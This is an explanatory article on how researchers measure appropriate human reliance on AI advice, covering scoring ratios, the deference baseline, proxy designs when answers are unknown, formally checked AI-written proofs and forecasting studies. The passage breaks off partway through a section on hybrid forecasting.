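# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI when the experimenters cannot verify the answers

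## What appropriate reliance is and how it is scored when answers are known

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It is studied mainly in human–computer interaction and psychology, and it matters wherever an AI advises and a person decides, such as when a radiologist reads a scan, a lender weighs a loan or a programmer reviews suggested code. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. To count either, researchers normally compare each decision with an answer key, the set of answers they treat as correct. They often have no such key for research questions, forecasts and long software projects, and most methods for these cases adapt scores first developed on tasks with known answers.

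### Trust is not reliance

Reliance is a person's behaviour towards an AI's output, which they may follow, adjust, check or reject. It differs from trust, which John Lee and Katrina See described in a widely cited 2004 article on automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable.

Trust in an adviser can differ from reliance on the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client, who may distrust the adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect people's decisions, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) calls trust neither necessary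 nor sufficient for reliance. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little), as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). One common explanation for misuse is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. Its rough opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a system, often after seeing it make mistakes. Automation bias explains only some over-reliance. A tired reviewer with forty seconds per case may accept a wrong answer without thinking the machine is superior, and the data would look the same if the reviewer did think so.

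### Answer, see the advice, answer again

The standard experiment comes from psychological research on advice-taking, where a "judge" gives an answer, hears from an adviser and then gives a final answer. In a typical version, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. Each correct decision earned 12 cents on top of a flat payment. Half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

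Experimenters record the first answer to learn whether a participant who ends up agreeing with a correct AI was influenced by the advice or would have said the same anyway. With the first and final answers and the answer key, they can sort every decision into one of eight combinations. The table gives these for an imaginary person who makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and would get 60 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right.

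| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | AI confirmed a right answer | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Person dropped a shared right answer | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person kept the right answer | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person switched to the right answer | 18 |
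| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Person found the right answer despite both | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | AI confirmed a wrong answer | 10 |

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four combinations in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an observer cannot tell there whose judgement the person followed. They build two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

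$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

In the example, RAIR is 18/30, or 0.60, and RSR is 7/10, or 0.70. Under-reliance is 1 − RAIR (12 of 30 cases), and over-reliance is 1 − RSR (3 of 10).

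Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Someone who switches at random 30% of the time will average a RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70. Adding the two ratios is therefore a quick check. A person who can't tell good advice from bad will get a sum near 1, and only the excess over 1 reflects discernment. The imaginary person's ratios add up to 1.30.

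Schemmer and colleagues' participants did much worse. Those who saw no explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which add up to about 1.01. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the weighted coin would have produced nearly the same two numbers, so a simpler reading is that these participants seldom changed their minds. With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a modest gain that only just reached statistical significance, while RSR hardly changed (69.5%). Average trust in the AI was nearly the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

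Asking people for a first answer changes the task. People who have already answered may anchor on their own answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered their RAIR figures. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer a one-step design in which the person sees the AI's recommendation straight away, since many real decisions work like that. But this design doesn't show what the person would have answered alone, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

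A second group working without AI can partly show how reviewers would have answered unaided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares reviewers who had AI help with reviewers who had none, and counts a case as appropriate reliance when the assisted reviewers agreed with a correct recommendation and the unassisted ones got the same point wrong. This comparison doesn't change the reviewers' task, but it can't show whether a particular assisted reviewer would have made the mistake without AI.

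### The deference baseline

Anyone can match an AI's accuracy by agreeing with it every time. That accuracy, the deference baseline, is the first thing to look for when a study reports that people working with an AI did well.

Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 decisions, and a person working alone would be right on 70, including 3 of the 5 that the AI gets wrong. If this person always agrees with the AI, the final score is 95% and RAIR is 1, but RSR is 0 because the person gives up all three of those right answers. A more careful person with the same knowledge keeps all three, and switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 28 cases where the AI is right and the person was first wrong. This person's RSR is 1 and RAIR is 0.86, but the final score is 94%, one point lower than that of the person who always agreed.

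The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *CA* be the number of cases where the person was first wrong and the advice correct, and *IA* the number where the person was first right and the advice incorrect. As long as people stick to answers on which they and the AI already agree,

$$\text{final right answers} = \text{AI's right answers} + \text{RSR} \times IA - (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times CA$$

The pair beats the AI only if the person rescues more answers than they spoil, the condition Schemmer and colleagues give. The imaginary person in the table rescues 7 and spoils 12, so the pair scores 75 against the AI's 80. That is still 15 more than the person scores alone, so a study that compared the pair only with the unaided person would report a success.

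When an AI is highly accurate, people have few of its errors to correct. Schoeffer and colleagues' formulas imply that anyone who overrides a 95%-accurate AI on more than a tenth of yes-or-no decisions must finish below 95%, however well they choose which ones to override, because the AI makes only five errors per hundred decisions. A person's final score is also not enough to determine how often they followed the AI. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person who also scores 70% may have followed all of its recommendations or as few as 40% of them.

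In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, using a one-step design with an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning they saw, so every group would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct recommendation with a mistake.

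Compared with the group that saw only the AI's verdict, the most accurate group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). Its members mostly agreed with the AI more, which raises accuracy when the AI is right three times in four. Mishra and colleagues make this point, but they also define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision. By that definition, the group that overrode the fewest wrong recommendations showed the most appropriate reliance.

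Some people do beat the baseline. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a tournament in which teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players gave a first guess, saw answers from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers reached 81.7%, higher than the 77.6% the teams would have scored by always picking the better AI answer. Gor and colleagues put over-reliance at 1.7% and under-reliance at 3.9%.

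Those rates are not directly comparable with the ones from the hotel reviews, though they look far better. In about half of the cases, the teams had no first answer or little confidence in it, which makes it easy to accept the AI's. The question writers also tried to write questions on which people and AI systems could make up for each other's gaps. When one of the two AI systems happened to repeat a team's wrong guess, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

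It also matters how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical model of people who combine an AI's evidence with their own without properly accounting for the overlap. In that model, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate, and under some conditions the AI does best alone. A low score may also come from misreading the case rather than from relying too much or too little on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two sources of loss.

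RSR is also hard to measure when an AI is accurate, because the AI makes few errors. In the 95% example, RSR rests on three decisions, so a single lapse moves it by 33 points. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting reviews so that their AI, which was 86% accurate, was wrong on half of the ones participants saw. This gave them enough errors to measure RSR, but it made the AI look much less accurate than it was.

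### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure appropriate reliance. Of 729 search results, only 22 were studies that had human participants, a decision made with AI advice and an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices, nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The evidence on reliance therefore comes mostly from laypeople doing short tasks in which they have little at stake.

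The studies also disagree on definitions. Ten follow what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' RAIR and RSR. The remaining two measure whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Switching from a wrong initial answer to the AI's correct one counts as "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme and, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

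The choice of definition changes the measured rates. The imaginary person in the table accepted 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, which on the traditional count is 65% over-reliance. But the person had already reached 10 of those 13 answers alone. Counting only the cases where the person started out right, over-reliance falls to 3 in 10, or 30%, while under-reliance rises from 12 of 80 (15%) to 12 of 30 (40%). Two papers could report either pair of numbers from the same 100 decisions, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret an over-reliance figure.

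Some common measures of reliance don't require an answer key. Researchers can count how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. For numerical estimates, they can compute the "weight of advice", the degree to which a person moves towards the AI's figure. These measure how much people rely on the AI, regardless of whether its advice is right. To judge whether that reliance is appropriate, experimenters have to know who was right in each case. Otherwise they can't determine which decisions belong in the denominators of RAIR and RSR, or establish the AI's accuracy for the deference baseline.

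AI safety researchers face the same difficulty in scalable oversight, the study of methods that help people supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably judge unaided. One way to test these methods is sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the result.

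## Why the answer is missing and which design that calls for

Experimenters who have no answer key should first work out why, because the reason determines what can replace it. The answer may not exist yet, as with a forecast of next year's inflation. It may cost too much to obtain. A team could check an AI-written literature review by hiring specialists to redo it, but few budgets would cover that for every review in a study. Experts may disagree about the answer, as they often do about whether a research idea is promising. Or no expert the team can reach may be able to determine the answer, as can happen with a long proof in a field with only a handful of specialists.

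A study can fail if the team misjudges why the answer is missing. If experts disagree about what makes a research idea good, waiting two years won't resolve the disagreement. If no available expert can follow a proof, a panel may return a verdict anyway, and the team will then score participants against a guess.

A single AI output may also lack an answer key for more than one reason. A research report might contain citations that anyone can look up, an experiment that would take a month to rerun, and a claim of novelty that specialists would argue about. It makes more sense to ask why the answer is missing for each claim than for the whole report.

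The table pairs each reason with a proxy design, which puts something measurable in place of the missing key.

| Why there is no key | Proxy design | Cost | Delay | What it measures | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer will come later | Delayed resolution: record decisions now and score them once the outcome arrives | Low per decision, but the team must track every outcome | Days to years | RAIR, RSR and the deference baseline on the real task | Questions that resolve soon may differ from the ones that matter, and the AI may be out of date by then |
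| A key costs too much | Planted errors: put known mistakes into the AI's output | Moderate, since someone must write believable mistakes | None | How many of the known mistakes people catch | Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own |
| Experts dispute the answer | Expert panel: use specialists' combined judgement as the key | High, with several specialists per case | Days to months | How closely people's decisions match the panel's | The specialists may share a mistake with each other or with the AI |
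| No available expert can judge | Sandwiching on a similar task that experts can judge | High | Days to months | How well non-experts supervise the AI on the similar task | The result may not carry over to the harder task |
| No available expert can judge, and no similar task exists | Agreement scores: compare the judgements of people who worked independently | Low | None | How consistent the judgements are | People who share a mistake can score as well as people who share the truth |

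When a key is expensive but obtainable, a team can also buy one for a random sample of decisions, but the sample may contain few useful cases. Of the imaginary person's 100 yes-or-no decisions, only 10 were cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. A random sample of 20 would include about two of these, far too few to estimate RSR. Planted errors avoid this problem because the team decides how many to include.

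### Making the task checkable

Before settling for a proxy, the team should ask whether it can change the task so that a machine can check the answer. For example, it could replace "Is this code well designed?", which has no answer key, with "Does this code pass these tests?" The new question is narrower, so the study will measure reliance on the AI only for what the tests cover.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available for AI systems that carry out research by themselves, from strongest to weakest. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run as code and physical experiments, while human judgement and an AI model's opinion are near the bottom. Of the 24 working systems in its August 2026 survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A successful rerun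 confirms only that the code produces the reported number. The developers may still have compared their method with a weak rival or picked the best of many attempts.

Another AI model can grade the answers cheaply, but its grades may be wrong. According to Ding and colleagues, ChemCrow's developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed results when it graded the 2023 chemistry agent's work. Today's models are far stronger, but a grader that makes the same mistake as the AI will still mark it as correct, and the study will then count people who caught the mistake as under-relying.

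Long before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs they had not checked, because nobody can personally verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Formal proofs remove much of the need for trust. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

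On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. About 45% of them came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use the language. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

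When a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, readers no longer need to judge the proof, but they still have to judge whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives the example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts those lines as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. If a misstatement were true but much weaker than the intended theorem, Lean could accept a valid proof of it.

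The size of this remaining job varies greatly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that one of OpenAI's manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but the result's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. By contrast, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

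Readers can also misjudge what the code covers. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed that "comes with Lean code" meant "the main result is proved" would have been wrong about one time in eight.

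Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

That left roughly 400 manuscripts with no code, and readers had to decide how far to rely on them. The withdrawal rate of three in 722, or 0.4%, gives little guidance, because few people could have read many of the papers closely in a day and all three withdrawals resulted from one mistake. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs within four days, which they consider normal for frontier research. They also note that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The accuracy of the posted manuscripts therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI, or the model, screened out the failures.

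According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, so the answer key for some manuscripts is only delayed. An experimenter could have asked mathematicians in October which results they would build on, then scored their decisions as the proofs arrived. But this key would only identify correct results, because the lack of a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is wrong. The study would collect cases for RAIR, where a mathematician doubted a correct result, and almost none for RSR. To measure over-reliance, the experimenter would also need manuscripts with known flaws, such as the three that OpenAI withdrew, earlier versions of the ones it repaired, or papers with planted errors.

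### What experimenters can record without a key

The simplest measure is how often people's final answers agree with the AI's. The imaginary person's did in 81 of 100 decisions, but in 60 of those the two had agreed from the start. A more informative measure is how often people switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. The imaginary person switched in 21 of 40 initial disagreements, or 52.5%.

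For numerical estimates, the formula for the weight of advice is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a manager expects a software project to take 10 weeks, the AI predicts 20 and the manager settles on 16. The weight of advice is 6/10, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the AI, and 1 means the manager adopted its figure. The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate and the advice nearly coincide. If the AI had predicted 10.5 weeks and the manager had settled on 12 for some other reason, the weight would be 4. Averages can also hide what people did. If half of a group ignores the AI and the other half copies it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if everyone had settled on the midpoint.

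Nothing in the formula indicates whether 0.6 is a good weight. If the manager's and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where σ_P and σ_A are the typical sizes of the person's and the AI's errors. If the AI's errors are typically half as large as the manager's, the best weight is 0.8 and the manager moved too little. If they are twice as large, it is 0.2 and the manager moved too far. Experimenters can only learn the sizes of the errors from projects that have finished.

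Experimenters can also record how long people spend checking, which sources they open and which tests they run, and can ask whether they would accept the AI's output unchecked. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) put that question to 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering. The participants had spent about 15 minutes using CoSLR, an AI system that helps to write systematic literature reviews. Asked to rate their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" from 1 to 5, 22 people chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3 and 19 chose 1 or 2.

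This trust rating does not show that 22 people would have left a real review unchecked. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to report that CoSLR saved them more time, although nobody had completed a review with it. Islam and colleagues suspect that the time-saving answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI, and the same could be true of the trust ratings.

### Why the amount of reliance doesn't show whether it was appropriate

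People whose judgement differs greatly can have identical rates of agreement and switching. In the same example of 100 decisions and 21 switches, the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements and the person was right in the other 10. The person's final score depends on which 21 of those 40 cases they switched in.

| Reviewer | Switches to correct advice (of 30) | Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | Agreement with the AI | Final right answers |
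|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice of cases | 21 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| The imaginary person | 18 | 3 | 81 | 75 |
| Worst choice of cases | 11 | 10 | 81 | 61 |

Without an answer key, the experimenters would see 81% agreement and 52.5% switching in all three rows, so they couldn't tell a reviewer who never fell for wrong advice from one who always did.

Approvals raise the same difficulty. CoSLR stops at certain checkpoints until the user approves its work, but Islam and colleagues note that one click can be enough. The record of an approval therefore doesn't show whether the user read any of the cited papers. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring users to open a source or confirm particular claims before moving on. That would produce a better record of effort, though people can open a paper without reading it.

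Even an accurate record of effort is no measure of success. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who hands a task to an AI and then decides how much effort, *s*, to put into checking the result. One version of their model sets the chance of finding an error, if there is one, at

$$\phi(s) = 1 - e^{-\alpha s}$$

where α is the worker's skill at finding errors. With one unit of effort, a worker with α = 1 finds 63% of errors and a worker with α = 0.2 finds 18%. A time log would show the same effort for both.

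The model also explains why a sensible worker might not check at all. To the worker, the net value of checking is

$$(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w - C_w\big] - C_v(s)$$

Here *p_a* is the chance that the AI is right, *b* + *ℓ* is the worker's gain from a success instead of a failure, *p_w* is the chance of succeeding when redoing the task, *C_w* is the cost of redoing it and *C_v* is the cost of checking. Suppose a success is worth 10 more than a failure, the worker succeeds 80% of the time when redoing the task, and redoing it costs 3. Each error the worker finds is then worth 5. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, a check that finds every error is worth 2 per task. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the same check is worth 0.25 per task, so a worker does better by skipping it when *C_v* is 1.

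Huang and colleagues point out that institutions usually judge workers by outcomes and don't see how they checked, so what is sensible for the worker can be bad for the institution. Experiments without an answer key have a further incentive problem, because the experimenters can't pay participants for right answers on the spot, and a flat fee gives them little financial reason to check anything. If participants then approve whatever they see, the payment scheme may be the cause.

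### How often people follow the AI and how well they choose

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats how often people follow the AI separately from how well they pick the cases in which to follow it. Its measure of the first, the reliance level, is the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final answer} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{first answer})$$

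This is the switching rate, which is 52.5% for the imaginary person and can be calculated without an answer key. It applies when people choose between two answers. The framework has no equivalent for estimates, where people often give an answer between the two.

Everything else in the framework requires the correct answers. The framework compares people's scores with two reference scores. The baseline is the score from always following either the AI or the person's own first answers, whichever is more accurate overall. In the example, the AI is more accurate, so the baseline is 80. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational reviewer who picks the answer more likely to be right in each case. If that reviewer could identify the right answer whenever there was one, the benchmark would be 90, because the person and the AI were both wrong in the other 10 cases.

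The next step is to calculate what the rational reviewer would score if they followed the AI only as often as the real person did. With 21 switches, all to correct advice, the reviewer would score 81. The person scored 75, 15 below the benchmark. In the framework's terms, nine of those 15 answers are reliance loss, from switching too rarely, and six are discrimination loss, from switching in the wrong cases. Dividing both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 10, gives losses of 0.9 and 0.6.

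A benchmark of 90 is generous because no real reviewer can always tell who is right. The framework treats this kind of benchmark as an upper limit and estimates a lower figure by grouping similar cases and choosing the better adviser for each group.

Separating the two losses can change the advice that follows from a study. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations brought no benefit because they made people rely on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* re-analysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often but lost very little by it. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling those people to trust the AI less would have done little good. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more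 accurate than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little from combining their answers with the AI's, which left the study almost no room to show a benefit from doing so.

The framework also gives a reason not to count every accepted AI mistake as over-reliance. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80 of them, and nothing about the questions indicates which 80. Following the AI every time gets 80 right. Following it on a random 80 and overruling it on the other 20 gets about 68 right. A person who always follows the AI has an RSR of 0 and, by the usual count, 20 cases of over-reliance, yet no other policy could be expected to do better with the same information.

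Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call the usual approach outcome-graded reliance, because it judges each decision by whether the advice proved right. Strategy-graded reliance judges the decision by how well the AI and the person could be expected to do at the time. By that standard, a mathematician who provisionally accepted one of OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts may have relied on it appropriately, if similar manuscripts were usually correct and a reasonable check would have missed the sign error. Someone who accepted a manuscript despite an obvious contradiction would have relied on it inappropriately, even if it later proved correct.

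Whether a strategy is good also depends on the stakes. If accepting a wrong result does nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and rejecting a result does neither harm nor good, people should accept only results that are more than 90% likely to be right. An 80% chance would be more than enough for choosing which paper to read next.

Strategy grading requires those probabilities, and a team without an answer key can't get them from its own task. It has to estimate the AI's accuracy on similar cases with known answers, then argue that the AI is about as accurate on the cases the team can't check. For the OpenAI manuscripts, the team would have to assume that the papers without Lean code are as reliable as the ones with it. That assumption could be wrong, because OpenAI may have found the sounder proofs easier to formalise.

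## Forecasting studies that wait for events or score forecasts before they resolve

Forecasting is the easiest case in which experimenters lack the answers, because the answers become known later. A team can record in March how people used an AI's forecasts, then score the forecasts in June once the outcomes are known. Until then nobody can look up the answers, and the AI's training data can't have contained them, which is a common worry with tests whose answers already exist.

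### How to run the study

A study with delayed resolution takes six steps.

1. Choose questions that a stranger could resolve. Each needs a date, a named source and a rule for odd cases. "Will inflation be high next year?" has none of these. "Will US consumer prices in June 2027 be at least 3% higher than in June 2026, according to the first official release?" has all three, since "first official release" settles what happens if statisticians later revise the figure.
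2. Freeze the AI. Write down the model version, its instructions and its tools, and keep them the same for every participant.
3. Record the person's first forecast, show the AI's, then record the revised forecast. Timestamp all three and keep them close together, or news that broke in between may explain the change.
4. Decide before the first outcome arrives how to treat cancelled questions, typing errors and extreme answers.
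5. Wait, then have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts resolve the questions.
6. Score the first forecast, the AI's forecast and the revised one.

The AI should also make its forecast without seeing any others. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) measured how much language models could improve existing forecasts from prediction markets (where people bet on events), forecasting crowds and statistical models. When a language model saw the existing forecast first, the improvement available from combining it with the model's own forecast fell by about half.

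Researchers who study an AI alone can avoid the wait by asking it about past events that happened after its training data ends. Tiwari and colleagues did this with a gap of at least 31 days, but could not rule out that some outcomes had leaked into the training data. This method does not work for studying reliance, because human participants may remember what happened.

### The Brier score and the best weight

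The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

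Suppose a person gives an event a 40% chance, sees that the AI gives it 70%, and revises their forecast to 60%. Their weight of advice is 20/30, or 0.67.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first forecast, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| AI's forecast, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Person's revised forecast, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Taking the advice improves the score by 0.20 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.20 if it doesn't. The experimenters can't tell from either result whether 0.67 was a sensible weight. In hindsight, the best forecast between 40% and 70% is 70% if the event happened and 40% if it didn't. Anyone who settled in between will therefore seem to have relied on the AI too little or too much.

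Many questions together are more informative. Suppose 55 events happen out of 100 questions like this one, each with the person at 40%, the AI at 70% and a revised forecast of 60%. The first forecasts and the AI's forecasts both score 0.27 on average, and the revised ones score 0.25. Forecasting 55% on each question, which gives the AI a weight of 0.5, would have scored 0.2475. The revised forecasts were better than both the AI's and the person's first ones, but the person still gave the AI slightly too much weight.

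Real forecasts differ from question to question, so the experimenters need a formula. The one that Tiwari and colleagues derive for combining an AI with an existing forecast also works when the existing forecast is a person's. Writing *f* for the first forecast, *a* for the AI's and *o* for the outcome, the fixed weight that would have scored best is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\sum (a-f)(o-f)}{\sum (a-f)^2}$$

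To get the weight the person really gave, *w*, replace the outcome *o* with the revised forecast. Giving *w* instead of λ\* on every question costs, on average,

$$(w-\lambda^{*})^2 \times \text{average of } (a-f)^2$$

In the example that is (0.67 − 0.5)² × 0.09, or 0.0025, the gap between 0.25 and 0.2475. Most people don't use a fixed weight. Someone who moves further on the questions where the AI has the better forecast can do better than a fixed weight of λ\*, while moving further where the AI's forecast is worse loses more than the formula implies. This corresponds to the earlier distinction between how often people follow an AI and how well they choose when to follow it.

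Both weights have to be calculated in the same way. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised their forecasts after seeing advice from a company's AI. The individual weights of advice averaged 0.38, but a single weight fitted to all the forecasts was 0.65. Such a fit normally gives large disagreements more influence, as the formula for λ\* does, so λ\* should be compared with the fitted weight.

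A team also needs far more questions than most studies have. With 100 questions like those in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the best weight runs from about 0.17 to 0.83, so the experimenters couldn't tell whether the person had relied on the AI too much or too little. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take about a thousand questions. Doubling the typical gap between the person's forecasts and the AI's would cut the number of questions needed to a quarter.

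If the forecast leads to a yes-or-no decision, such as investing when the chance of success is above 50%, the team can also calculate RAIR and RSR once the outcomes are known. The deference baseline is the AI's Brier score.

### One question that changed a result

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger of having few questions. In November 2023, 991 people were asked to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the value of the dollar in roubles and the month's migrant arrivals in Europe by sea. Participants had a chat assistant open while they worked. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, the frequencies of similar past events.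 The control group had a weaker model that was told not to forecast.

The study measured error as the absolute distance from the true value instead of using the Brier score, because the answers were quantities and not probabilities. Compared with the control group, errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the deliberately poor one, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is odd, because the poor assistant's own forecasts were further off on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

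Much of the oddity came from the third question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate (roughly, its total computing power). Many people gave answers that were far too low, and some seem to have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast in the group with the poor assistant was 100,000 times higher, which brought it closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question after seeing the data, and they say the comparison between the assistants needs replicating. The group with the poor assistant was still more accurate on two of the remaining five questions.

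The experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI appropriately. Participants gave only one forecast per question and made none before getting the AI's advice, so nobody can calculate how much weight they gave it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism behind the gain. No group worked without AI. Although 991 people took part, they all forecast the same six outcomes. Adding participants would have made the estimated effect on those six questions more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether it holds for other questions.

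Schoenegger and colleagues' way of awarding prizes is worth copying. They drew three winners of $100 at random from the ten most accurate forecasters, because a prize for the single best one encourages people to gamble on extreme answers.

### Hybrid forecasting in 2026

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in Berkeley, California. The study used 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The main part had 78 participants in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions, and each member entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

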